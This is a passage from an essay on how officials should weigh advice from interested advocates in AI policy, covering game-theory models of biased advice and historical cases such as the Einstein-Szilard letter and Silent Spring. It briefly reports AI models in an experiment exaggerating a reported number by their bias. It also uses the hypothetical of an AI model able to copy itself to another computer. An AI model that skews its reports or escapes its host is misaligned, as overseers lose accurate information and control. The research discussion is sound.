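| 0.025 | 4 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.11 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.033 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser can convey nothing, and the official does as well by guessing 0.5 every time.

Because the categories widen towards the top, the strongest warnings are the least precise. With b = 0.05, a call for light rules lets the official place the right level within the bottom 0.13 of the scale, but a call for strict rules narrows it only to the top 0.53. The adviser is always tempted to move up a category, and refrains only because the next one would lead to stricter rules than even the adviser wants. So when an adviser who favours more regulation than the official does asks for drastic measures, the official learns that the problem is fairly serious but not how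 serious. If the same adviser says a light rule is enough, the official can take that almost literally. Likewise, when a company wants weaker rules than the official does, its strongest reassurances are the least precise.

The adviser gains nothing on average from being biased, because the official corrects for the exaggeration. The resulting rules are no stricter overall but are less accurate, and the adviser dislikes the errors too. An advocate who could commit to telling the truth would be better off, so advocates have a good reason to build a reputation for honesty.

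The formula gives an upper limit on how much an adviser reveals. The adviser may reveal less, because if the official ignores the advice, the adviser has no reason to say anything meaningful. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the limit allows. They also had eight AI models play the adviser. Without hints about the theory, the models typically reported the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number.

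An official who wants more detailed advice can look for advisers with a smaller bias, b, or move closer to the adviser's aims. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) describes research on agencies that industry partly captures through the second route. An agency needs officials whose preferences are closer to the industry's to get information from it, so partial capture can happen without anyone buying the agency. An office that relied on safety advocates for information could drift towards their aims for the same reason.

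### When opposing advocates help

Officials usually hear from several advisers, and whether that helps depends partly on whether the advisers can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) divides most models of advice into cheap talk, in which advisers can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold evidence but not fake it.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied verifiable disclosure and found that a well-informed, sophisticated official may not need competing advisers. If a company would obviously publish a good safety test, the official can assume that an unpublished one went badly. Companies with middling results then publish them to avoid suspicion, until only those with the worst results keep quiet. A naive official will not draw these conclusions, and competition between advisers does not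 generally make up for that, though it can if their interests are opposed enough. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, they are opposed enough for everything to come out if, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser wants it known.

AI policy only partly meets the condition that every important fact is known to someone who wants to reveal it. Safety groups want officials to know if a model is dangerous, and its developer wants them to know if it is safe. But safety groups can't reveal an alarming test result that only the developer has seen. Some facts also suit neither side, for example that a cheap measure nobody is campaigning for would remove most of the risk.

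The direction of each adviser's bias matters when an official can't verify advice and advisers face no penalty for misleading. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) modelled two advisers who know the same facts and speak in public, one after the other. If both want stricter rules than the official does, the official does best to consult only the less biased one. With biases of 1/40 and 1/9, consulting only the less biased adviser leaves an average squared error of 0.0083. If both advisers' messages influence the decision, the lowest possible error is 0.0247, because the top category, within which the official can't tell cases apart, grows from 0.40 to 0.66 of the scale.

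By this reasoning, an official learns no more from ten safety groups that want the same law than from the most moderate of them alone, and the same is true of ten companies that oppose it. This result assumes that everyone knows the same facts, so a group that has run its own tests can still give the official new information.

Advisers who lean in opposite directions can do much better. Suppose a lobbyist wants weaker rules than the official does, and an advocate wants rules 0.2 stricter than the official does. The lobbyist first proposes a level of strictness. The official adopts it unless the advocate then proposes a level at least 0.4 higher (twice the advocate's bias), in which case the official adopts the advocate's.

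If the right level is 0.3 and the lobbyist says so, the advocate, who would prefer 0.5, accepts it, because objecting would lead to a level of at least 0.7, which is no closer to 0.5. If the lobbyist says 0.2 instead, the advocate objects and gets 0.6. The lobbyist therefore tells the truth, since lying would lead to a stricter rule.

This works whenever the right level is below 0.6, because above that the scale has no room for an objection 0.4 higher. An advocate with a bias of 0.3 would convey nothing if the official consulted them alone, but the same exchange would reveal any level below 0.4. It fails if both advisers have extreme biases, of half the scale or more. The published version of *A model of expertise* (2001) adds that the official can learn the whole truth if the advisers may rebut each other. Lu (2017), however, finds that full disclosure is impossible once the official allows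 for errors in what the advisers observe, though people with small and opposite biases are still worth consulting.

Most real advisers fall between Kartik's two families because they can lie, but risk their reputation or a lawsuit if they do. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) finds that adding an opposed source improves the official's decisions if that source has enough to lose by lying, because it then restrains the existing source without adding much distortion of its own. By that reasoning, a research institute with a long record makes a better counterweight than a campaign group that can close down after one election. The paper also finds that competition is not always better than a single source, because an official who is sceptical enough can learn almost everything from one.

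All these models assume that the advisers already know the facts, but someone has to find them first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why partisans may be better at finding them. If a government hires one investigator to look for evidence both for and against a rule, it may reward them only if their findings change policy. Once that investigator has found a danger, they have no reason to look for signs that it is exaggerated, since those would restore the status quo and they would lose the reward. Two partisans who each gain only if their own side wins will both keep looking. Each will also hide what hurts their case, so the official needs to hear both. An official who refused to meet anyone with a stake in AI would miss a good deal of evidence, although they would also avoid a good deal of distortion.

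### Where the models fail

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the official knows the adviser's bias exactly. Suppose instead that the official in the first example cannot tell whether an adviser is disinterested or gains from alarm, and thinks the two equally likely. A warning then raises the official's estimate of the chance of danger to 29%. It also raises the estimated chance that the adviser gains from alarm, from 50% to 66%, because such advisers warn more often. A disinterested adviser therefore loses trust by giving an honest warning. With AI companies, even the direction of the bias can be unclear. A licensing law might raise the value of Anthropic's shares by keeping out rivals, or lower it by delaying products.

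The models of bias also don't allow for sincere error. An adviser with no stake in the outcome may still warn about 80% of safe systems because they misread the evidence. Their warnings deserve the same discount as those of the adviser who gains from alarm, but no financial disclosure would reveal the problem. This probably matters a lot in AI, where people who already feared the technology were more likely to take up safety work and people who didn't were more likely to start companies.

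Officials make a different mistake when they treat advisers who share sources as independent. Two disinterested advisers who independently reach the same warning should raise the official's belief from 20% to 69%. If the second is only repeating the first, the belief should stay at 43%, where the first warning left it. Many safety advocates have read the same few authors and are funded by the same few donors, and many of their opponents depend on the same investors, so counting the advisers on either side overstates the evidence.

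Unequal resources make selective evidence harder to spot. Suppose that a safety test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time and rightly clears a safe one 70% of the time. A single clean result should lower the official's belief in danger from 20% to about 3%. But a rich company could run ten independent tests and publish only a clean one. Even a dangerous model would pass at least one of the ten 65% of the time, so an official who knew that the company had run ten tests, but not the other nine results, should lower their belief only to about 14%. A well-funded advocacy group could do the same with alarming results. An opponent who can afford only one test will often fail to expose such selective reporting.

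### Testimony and arguments

Someone who rejects a claim because of the speaker's circumstances, such as their job or investments, is making what philosophers call a circumstantial ad hominem. Textbooks often list this as a fallacy, but whether it is one depends on what the speaker has offered.

Suppose the owner of a testing firm tells an official that an AI model can copy itself to another computer. If the owner offers no evidence, the official should discount the claim because such claims bring the firm business. Bayes' rule requires this discount, so it is not a fallacy. If the owner hands over instructions and the official's own staff repeat the demonstration, the owner's interest no longer matters to that result, because the demonstration would have worked whoever wrote the instructions. But that interest could still have led the owner to leave things out, such as nine earlier attempts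 that failed.

To refute Andreessen's argument about cartels or Soares's argument about extinction, a critic therefore has to find a false premise or a faulty step. Andreessen's investments and Soares's income from a bestseller do not refute their arguments.

Most advocacy mixes testimony with argument. A case for licensing may include a claim about what today's models can do, which a laboratory can test, and a five-year forecast that nobody can test yet. An official should have the claim tested and discount the forecast according to the forecaster's stake in the outcome. Many officials have no staff who can do the testing, so they have to take even a checkable argument on trust, as they would testimony, until someone else checks it. An opponent with the skill to find mistakes may do that as well as a neutral expert.

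## Historical cases of a text followed by state action

Several famous texts appeared shortly before a government did roughly what their authors wanted. The timing doesn't show that the texts caused the decisions, because the governments may have already been planning them or acted for other reasons.

Political scientists study such cases by process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case by checking each link between the supposed cause and the decision. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) grades evidence by how much it can prove. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out, as when a murder suspect was out of town that night, but passing the test doesn't prove it. A "smoking gun" confirms an explanation, though its absence doesn't rule the explanation out. A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. Very rarely, a single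 fact confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest.

To apply this to a text, a historian asks whether the decision-maker read it or heard about its contents, whether the government was already acting, whether plans then changed, and whether archives connect the change to the text. If nobody involved knew of the text, it had no effect. If the plans predate the text, as the Senate bill on catastrophic AI risks predated Coxon's resignation, the text can at most have helped them along. A note from the time that gives the text as the reason for the change is close to conclusive evidence, though officials sometimes cite a text to justify what they already wanted to do.

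### The Einstein-Szilard letter and the atomic bomb

In July 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that uranium and graphite together might sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967) that he went to Albert Einstein because he wanted to warn Belgium, which controlled the Congo's uranium. Their contact led to a letter dated 2 August 1939 to President Franklin Roosevelt, in which Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and urged the government to support the research because he believed Germany was doing so.

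Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt, held on to Einstein's letter until he could present it to the president in person on 11 October. The Library of Congress (2020) describes him reading it aloud and adding his own comments, while the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* describes him reading from his own cover letter. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the cost, but he changed his mind over breakfast the next day. On 19 October he wrote to Einstein that he had found the material "of such import" that he had convened a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*). Historians rarely find more direct evidence that a text led to state action. Little was under way before Roosevelt acted, since the Army and Navy had already declined to fund the scientists, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*.

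The letter's immediate result was small. The new committee met on 21 October and reported on 1 November. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* notes that the committee's report mentioned a bomb as a possibility and made eight recommendations, some of which were never carried out. In February 1940 the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, released $6,000. Szilard recalled that he and his colleagues had wanted official recognition so that they could raise private funds. They had not sought federal money, which came up at the meeting through "a comedy of errors". From June 1939 to April 1940, he wrote, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on whether a chain reaction was possible.

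Szilard then wrote a paper on how to build a chain reaction, and Einstein warned the government in another letter that Szilard would publish it if officials were not interested. The committee met again in April but agreed to go forward only on a small scale. By early 1941 its members had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon (Wellerstein, 2014, *A bomb without Einstein?*).

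A British report changed that. The MAUD Committee, which Britain set up in spring 1940, built on calculations by two other refugees, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch. Its members estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, received a draft in July 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to Washington to find out why nobody had replied to the British reports, he found that Briggs had put them in his safe without showing them to his committee, according to the Nuclear Museum. Oliphant bypassed Briggs, and his message reached Bush through the physicist Ernest Lawrence.

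On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost. An American review confirmed the main conclusions in November, though it estimated that a bomb would need anywhere from 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium. Roosevelt gave tentative approval on 19 January 1942, after the United States had entered the war, in a handwritten note reproduced in the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

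Historians disagree about how much the 1939 letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital. The Department of Energy calls the MAUD report the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible. Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without the letter, and points out that Roosevelt had already heard about fission. He says the letter became so famous because the government slipped it into many early copies of Smyth's report after the war, since the support of a well-known pacifist helped justify the bomb.

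The evidence favours Wellerstein on the bomb, though the letter did lead to the committee. The MAUD report was also the work of a few scientists, so the case still shows that a small group can get a state to act. These scientists had a worked-out plan, and Bush and Roosevelt thought highly of them, much as Haas's theory of expert networks would predict.

Einstein and Szilard were right about the physics but wrong to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said he would "never [have] lifted a finger" had he known Germany would fail. Szilard also gained a little from the policy he had urged. From November 1940 he drew $4,000 a year under a $40,000 government contract with Columbia University. He recalled that the salary was deliberately low because he had helped persuade the government to pay for the work.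 No disclosure form in 1939 could have shown this interest, because he did not have it yet.

### *The Jungle* and the food laws of 1906

Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to convert readers to socialism. A socialist newspaper, *Appeal to Reason*, paid him $500 in advance for a novel about "wage slavery", and in October 1904 he went to Chicago, where meatpacking workers had just lost a strike. When the book came out in February 1906, readers cared much more about a few pages on filthy meat than about the workers. On 30 June, President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act and the Food and Drugs Act. The book had a much more direct effect on the meat law than on the food and drugs law.

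*The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle* (Wade, 1991) describes how Roosevelt had advance copies of the novel and sent two sets of investigators to Chicago. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture visited 21 plants and found good and bad conditions, sometimes in the same room. They called Sinclair's story of poisoned rats going into the meat a "deliberate misrepresentation of fact". Roosevelt found their report too vague and held it back. He then relied on a harsher report by Charles Neill and James Reynolds, which he published on 4 June with a letter that stressed the worst findings.

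Roosevelt used the second report to pressure Congress. Klein quotes the writer Deborah Blum, who says that he used it "as a bludgeon" by threatening to release more. Germany and France banned American meat, and the packers, who were losing contracts, agreed to a law. But Congress had already authorised federal inspection in 1890-91, largely to reassure European buyers, and by 1900 inspectors were working in 149 packinghouses. Roosevelt had also been fighting the packers in court, and lost a case against their executives in March 1906. *The Jungle* therefore helped a president who already wanted to discipline the industry.

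The Food and Drugs Act has a much longer history. A member of Congress introduced the first broad bill in 1879, and nearly 100 food and drug bills followed, according to the FDA's *Part I*. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture from 1883, did the most to organise support. According to Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law*, he toured the country giving speeches and brought together chemists, doctors, state officials, women's clubs and the more reputable food companies. Between 1898 and 1900, Wiley sought a compromise at three national congresses among opposing interests such as butter and margarine makers. From 1902, his "Poison Squad" experiments, which tested preservatives on volunteers, got the subject into the newspapers.

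Wiley's campaign was close to success before the novel came out. Roosevelt asked Congress for a law in December 1905, and the Senate passed one by 63 to 4 on 21 February 1906. EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* recounts that the House Speaker, Joseph Cannon, kept the bill off the calendar and that it seemed dead by early March, but the meat scandal revived it.

FDA historians call Sinclair's novel the "final precipitating force" in one account, and in another they say the law owed just as much to Wiley's persistence. These accounts are compatible because Wiley's coalition largely explains why there was a bill to pass, while the novel helps explain why it passed that summer. The sequence fits Kingdon's model of policy windows well.

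The book's accuracy remains in dispute. Young writes that a government inquiry confirmed the filthy conditions. Wade replies that Neill and Reynolds, when they testified, limited their criticisms to canning and preserving, and that they could not verify some of what Sinclair had told them. Roosevelt said in private that three quarters of Sinclair's claims were "absolute falsehoods". The plants were dirty, but Sinclair picked the worst details and added to them. The example supports critics who say that an alarming text can lead a government to act without being accurate, although the laws may still have been good.

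Sinclair stood to gain money and fame from the scandal, and he got both. In September 1905 he assured a publisher that the "spoiled meat sensations" would make the book a success, though he later said that he had come across the bad meat by chance, and had aimed at the public's heart but hit its stomach. The book did not bring about the socialism he wanted, and he said he had failed.

### *Silent Spring* and DDT

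Rachel Carson, a former federal biologist, argued in *Silent Spring* that careless use of DDT and other pesticides was killing wildlife and might be harming people. *The New Yorker* printed excerpts in June 1962, and the book came out in September. On 29 August a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether his departments should look more closely at pesticides, and he answered that they already were, particularly since Carson's book.

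President Kennedy's science advisers published their report, *Use of Pesticides*, on 15 May 1963. They wrote that people had generally not known pesticides were toxic until *Silent Spring* appeared, and recommended that the country aim to stop using the persistent ones. Kennedy's public answer and the report both mention the book, so its influence on the government's review is hard to doubt.

The decision to ban DDT came nine years later and had other causes. American use had peaked in 1959 at about 80 million pounds and fell below 12 million by the early 1970s. The Department of Agriculture had begun to phase out its own spraying in 1958, four years before the book. In 1967, a group of scientists and a lawyer on Long Island who had taken a county to court over its spraying founded the Environmental Defense Fund, and they later sued the federal government. In January 1971, an appeals court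 ordered William Ruckelshaus, head of the new Environmental Protection Agency, to begin proceedings to cancel DDT's approval.

A hearing examiner advised Ruckelshaus in April 1972 to keep the uses of DDT that farmers considered essential. Ruckelshaus overruled him on 14 June and ended almost all use from the end of the year. Thomas Dunlap's history *DDT* (1981) gives a large role to the scientists and lawyers who took up the case. Carson, who had died in 1964, did a great deal to create the public concern on which they relied, but the process also involved a lawsuit, a new agency and a contested ruling, so the outcome can't be credited to one author.

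Carson's evidence on wildlife has held up well. Researchers strengthened it in 1967 and 1968, when they connected DDT to thin eggshells in birds of prey. Her warnings about cancer had less support. She gained from book sales, but she was already a bestselling writer and she faced a costly campaign by chemical companies. Some of her opponents have exaggerated her influence as much as her admirers have, by blaming her for malaria deaths abroad. The 1972 order still allowed exports of DDT and its use against disease, and Carson had never called for an end to all pesticides.

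### Fiction that reached presidents

Fred Kaplan's history of cyber conflict, *Dark Territory* (2016), describes how a film led Ronald Reagan to ask about computer security. On 4 June 1983, Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, at Camp David. A few days later, at a meeting on nuclear weapons, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

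Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film prompted the question. Its effect on the directive is less certain, because the directive came 15 months later. In between, in the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of young Milwaukee hackers who had entered dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The Pentagon had already opened a computer security centre in 1981, and the directive replaced an earlier one from the Carter administration. The film probably sped up work that specialists had wanted for years.

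The film's writers had consulted one of those specialists, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been warning about insecure networks since 1967. Ware's papers had reached other experts, but the film brought his concern to a president. NSDD-145 then gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting civilian computers. Congress thought this went too far, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it gave most of that role to a civilian agency.

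Bill Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, about an attack on New York with an engineered virus, soon after it came out in late 1997. Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad report in *Germs* (2001) that the novel alarmed Clinton enough for him to ask officials how realistic it was. In April 1998 he met a group of scientists to discuss biological weapons. On 22 May he signed a directive on unconventional threats and announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines. He then asked Congress for almost $300 million more.

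Clinton's interest changed after he read the novel, but his government was already working on the subject. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and Clinton signed a counter-terrorism directive that June. Congress funded training for city emergency services in 1996. Officials were also worried about Iraq's weapons and what defectors had revealed about the Soviet germ programme. The novel may have expanded the plans or sped them up, but they would very likely have existed without it.

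Preston and the makers of *WarGames* had an obvious interest in frightening people, since they were selling thrillers. Neither work was evidence of a real threat. They were useful because each president asked someone who knew the subject to check the story. After that, the experts' answers mattered more than the film or the novel.

### Population control and austerity

Writers also get blamed for bad policies, and the same questions apply. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead with a proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children. In 1976-77, during emergency rule, India sterilised more than eight million people, many under threat of losing pay, housing or other benefits.

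It is doubtful that Ehrlich caused the sterilisations, because India had run a national family planning programme since 1952 and states were paying people to be sterilised before his book appeared. President Lyndon Johnson had also tied food aid to population policy in the mid-1960s. In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly traces the population control movement through decades of work by foundations, governments and international agencies. Ehrlich made the cause popular with the American public, which may have made foreign pressure easier to sustain.

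China's one-child policy, which began around 1980, has an even weaker link to Ehrlich's book. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that a missile scientist, Song Jian, helped persuade China's leaders with computer projections that drew on European research. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai, in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015), emphasise that officials were already enforcing birth limits throughout the 1970s. Neither explanation depends on Ehrlich's influence. His central forecast was wrong, because harvests grew faster than he expected and famine on the scale he predicted never came. He gained book sales and fame from the warning and helped found a campaign group, Zero Population Growth, but there is little reason to doubt that he believed what he wrote.

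The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff have faced a similar charge over spending cuts after the 2008 financial crisis. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) compared rich countries since the Second World War and found that growth averaged −0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income, and around 3% or more at lower levels of debt. Politicians took this to mean that debt became dangerous above 90%.

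Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the result. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and in April 2013 he published a correction with Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. They found three problems:

- A formula left out the first five countries in the alphabetical list, from Australia to Denmark.
- The data omitted several early years in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debt and, for the most part, reasonable growth.
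- The average gave each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above 90%.

Because of the weighting, one year in New Zealand (1951), when the economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 years in Britain with average growth of 2.4%. Only seven countries were left in the high-debt group, so that year lowered the average by more than a percentage point. The formula error, which got most of the publicity, accounted for only about 0.3 points. With all three problems corrected, growth averaged 2.2% in countries with debts above 90% of GDP, compared with 3.2% in those with debts of 60% to 90%.

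Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their other choices. They pointed out that growth was still lower at high debt, and that their later work had found a gap of about the same size. The corrected figures do show a gap, but no sudden drop at 90%. They also cannot show whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt.

George Osborne, soon to be Britain's finance minister, cited the paper's 90% figure in a lecture in February 2010. Paul Ryan relied on the paper in a Republican budget plan, and Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs, referred to it in a letter to finance ministers in February 2013. But David Cameron, Osborne's party leader, had announced an "age of austerity" in April 2009, before the paper existed, and Greece cut spending because lenders would no longer finance its debts on terms it could afford. If austerity had depended on the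 paper, governments should have changed course after April 2013, but they did not obviously do so. The paper gave politicians a respectable argument and may have won over some who were undecided, but this is poor evidence that two economists caused austerity.

Reinhart and Rogoff had no known financial stake in the result, yet their headline number was wrong, and the error stood for three years until a student with access to the spreadsheet exposed it.

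### From Hayek to Thatcher

Friedrich Hayek's ideas took more than 30 years and a good deal of organisation to gain influence in Britain. In 1945 Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot, read a condensed magazine version of *The Road to Serfdom*, in which Hayek argued that central planning leads to tyranny. Fisher visited Hayek in London and said he was thinking of going into politics. Hayek told him to reach the intellectuals instead, advice that matched the theory Hayek published four years later.

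Fisher made money from chicken farming and founded the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in 1955. Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon, who ran it from the late 1950s, published short, readable pamphlets by economists on subjects such as rents, pensions and exchange controls. They aimed the pamphlets at journalists, teachers and students, and for years few ministers took much notice. In 1974, after the Conservatives lost office, the former minister Keith Joseph turned to the IEA for ideas and founded another think tank with Margaret Thatcher. She became party leader in 1975 and prime minister in 1979, and her government abolished exchange controls within six months.

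Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that she first read *The Road to Serfdom* as a student at Oxford, and after the 1979 election she thanked Harris for the IEA's groundwork. This matches Keynes's prediction that politicians act in middle age on what they read when young. But she is only one politician, and many others who read Hayek as students went on to vote for planning.

Historians disagree about how much the institute changed policy. Richard Cockett argues in *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1994) that the IEA and its allies brought about a revolution in economic opinion. Andrew Denham and Mark Garnett are much more sceptical in *British Think-Tanks and the Climate of Opinion* (1998). Inflation of more than 24% in 1975 had already discredited the old policies. In 1976 the Labour government adopted targets for the money supply and cut spending as it sought a loan from the International Monetary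 Fund. Some turn towards the market would probably have come without the IEA. The institute's pamphlets better explain particular measures, such as the quick end of exchange controls, than the turn as a whole.

The IEA also depended on donations from companies, many of which stood to gain from lower taxes and lighter regulation. Harris and Seldon held their views before the donors paid them, so the money probably affected which economists got a platform more than what any of them believed.

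### Comparing the cases

| Text | Link to the decision | Action already under way | Evidence sound | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein-Szilard letter | Strong for the committee, weak for the bomb | Hardly any | Yes on physics, no on German success | Research support, later a small salary |
| MAUD report | Strong | Yes, on a small scale | Largely | No clear private gain |
| *The Jungle* | Strong for the meat law, partial for the food law | Yes, for decades | Mixed | Sales, fame and a political cause |
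| *Silent Spring* | Strong for the 1963 report, indirect for the DDT ban | Partly | Strong on wildlife, weaker on cancer | Sales |
| *WarGames* | Strong for Reagan's question, probable for the directive | Yes | Fiction, but experts confirmed the risk | Ticket sales |
| *The Cobra Event* | Good for Clinton's interest, weak for the plans | Yes | Fiction about a real threat | Sales |
| *The Population Bomb* | Weak | Yes | No, the main forecast failed | Sales, fame and a campaign group |
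| *Growth in a Time of Debt* | Often cited, weak as a cause | Yes | No sudden drop at 90% | Reputation |
| Hayek and the IEA | Strong for Thatcher's views, disputed for policy | Partly | Disputed | Donations from business |

In most of the well-documented cases, the text first led to an inquiry. Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium after the Einstein–Szilard letter in 1939, and Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago after *The Jungle*. Kennedy's science advisers wrote a report on pesticides after *Silent Spring*, and Reagan asked a general whether the hacking in *WarGames* was possible. An inquiry takes little effort and doesn't commit the government to further action, so one persuasive text can be enough to start one. The later results needed far more. Among other things, the atomic bomb took a war, the food law took a 27-year campaign, and the DDT ban took a lawsuit.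 If a legislator holds a hearing after reading a book, that is good evidence that the book influenced what the legislator paid attention to, but much weaker evidence that it influenced the law.

The texts also depended on other people to spread them. Sachs got Einstein's letter to the president, Oliphant and Bush did the same for the MAUD report, and Fisher spent a fortune promoting Hayek's ideas. The influence of Szilard or Carson looks enormous for one person, but more ordinary when we also count the people who did the rest of the work.

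Accuracy had little to do with success. Sinclair invented details and helped win two laws, while the careful MAUD report sat in a safe. An author's financial interest was also a poor guide to accuracy. Szilard was right about the physics, although he later drew a salary from the work he had promoted. Reinhart and Rogoff were wrong with no money at stake. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern.

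### Why success stories cannot give a rate

These cases are a misleading sample because they are famous for the state action that followed. Suppose that 1,000 books call for some government action and ten of them bring it about. If historians remember all ten successes but only five of the 990 failures, then two thirds of the books they remember changed policy, compared with 1% of all the books. Studying the successes more closely does not remove this selection bias.

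Coincidence makes the problem worse. Suppose 50 of the 990 failures came out just before a government acted for unrelated reasons. Sixty books would then seem to have worked, but only ten of them would have made any difference. Process tracing can help identify those ten, but it cannot find the other 940 failures, which nobody has any reason to study.

Szilard's later attempt to influence nuclear policy failed. In spring 1945, with Germany close to defeat, he doubted that the United States still needed the bomb, and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again to get him a meeting. Roosevelt died before they could meet. His successor, Harry Truman, referred Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was eager to use the weapon, according to *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*. In June Szilard helped write the Franck Report, which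 warned of a nuclear arms race. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Szilard and Einstein had approached the same president as in 1939, with better access and a stronger reputation, but this time they were asking the government to stop a project on which it had spent years and a great deal of money.

People who tell these stories also often have a reason to exaggerate a text's influence. Authors and publishers like to claim that a book changed history, and a think tank can raise money by claiming to have influenced a prime minister. Critics may inflate an author's power to blame them for the result, as Carson's opponents did. Neither side has much reason to report that a text made no difference.

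To estimate how often texts influence policy, a researcher would have to choose the texts before knowing what happened. One could take every bestseller on a public danger from a given year, or every open letter sent to a president, and follow them all for a period fixed in advance. Hardly anyone has done this for books. Influence is easier to estimate when a programme reaches some officials before others, as with the economics seminars that many American judges attended. Researchers could still follow recent letters and books about AI this way, because the ones that governments ignored are still fairly easy to find.

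## Experiments and natural experiments on persuading officials and the public

Researchers can avoid the bias towards famous successes by choosing who will receive a message before anyone knows whether it works. If they choose at random, recipients and non-recipients should be alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably the message's effect. In a natural experiment, an event or rule outside the researchers' control divides people in a similar way.

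### Research findings and Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that information alone can change what a government does comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran a trial at a 2016 convention for mayors about to start a new term. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and left another 937 uninvited. The presenter explained what earlier studies had found about such letters, showed a sample, and handed out a printed summary.

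Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they tended to be younger and better educated than those who did not. To keep these differences from biasing the result, Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who stayed away. They estimated that attending raised the chance that a municipality was using reminders 15 to 24 months later by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, the gain was about 4 points.

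Interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations reached at least one official in 81% of the municipalities. Tax officials' answers gave almost the same estimate as the mayors' own, so the mayors were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

A companion experiment with 764 local officials, mostly mayors, tested how research changes beliefs. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. They could then give up lottery tickets to see the result of a real trial, and on average gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they typically moved their estimates about 30% of the way towards it, though around a quarter did not move at all. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but not by enough. They gave one study less than twice the weight of another, although it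 had 11 times as many participants.

Mayors are easy to persuade to send reminder letters, because the letters cost little, offend few people, bring in money that mayors want, and can be ordered without winning a vote. The trial also cannot show that the evidence itself persuaded the mayors, because a bare recommendation from the same respected organisers might have worked as well. In AI policy, the nearest equivalent is an agency head who learns of a cheap safety test and adopts it. It is much harder to get a licensing law that companies oppose just by informing someone.

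### Good news and bad news

Officials who want evidence may still misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by video. About a fifth worked for governments, and the rest were aid staff or researchers. Each person guessed how much a school programme would raise enrolment and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. They then saw made-up study results that were randomly better or worse than their guess, with wide, narrow or no margins of error.

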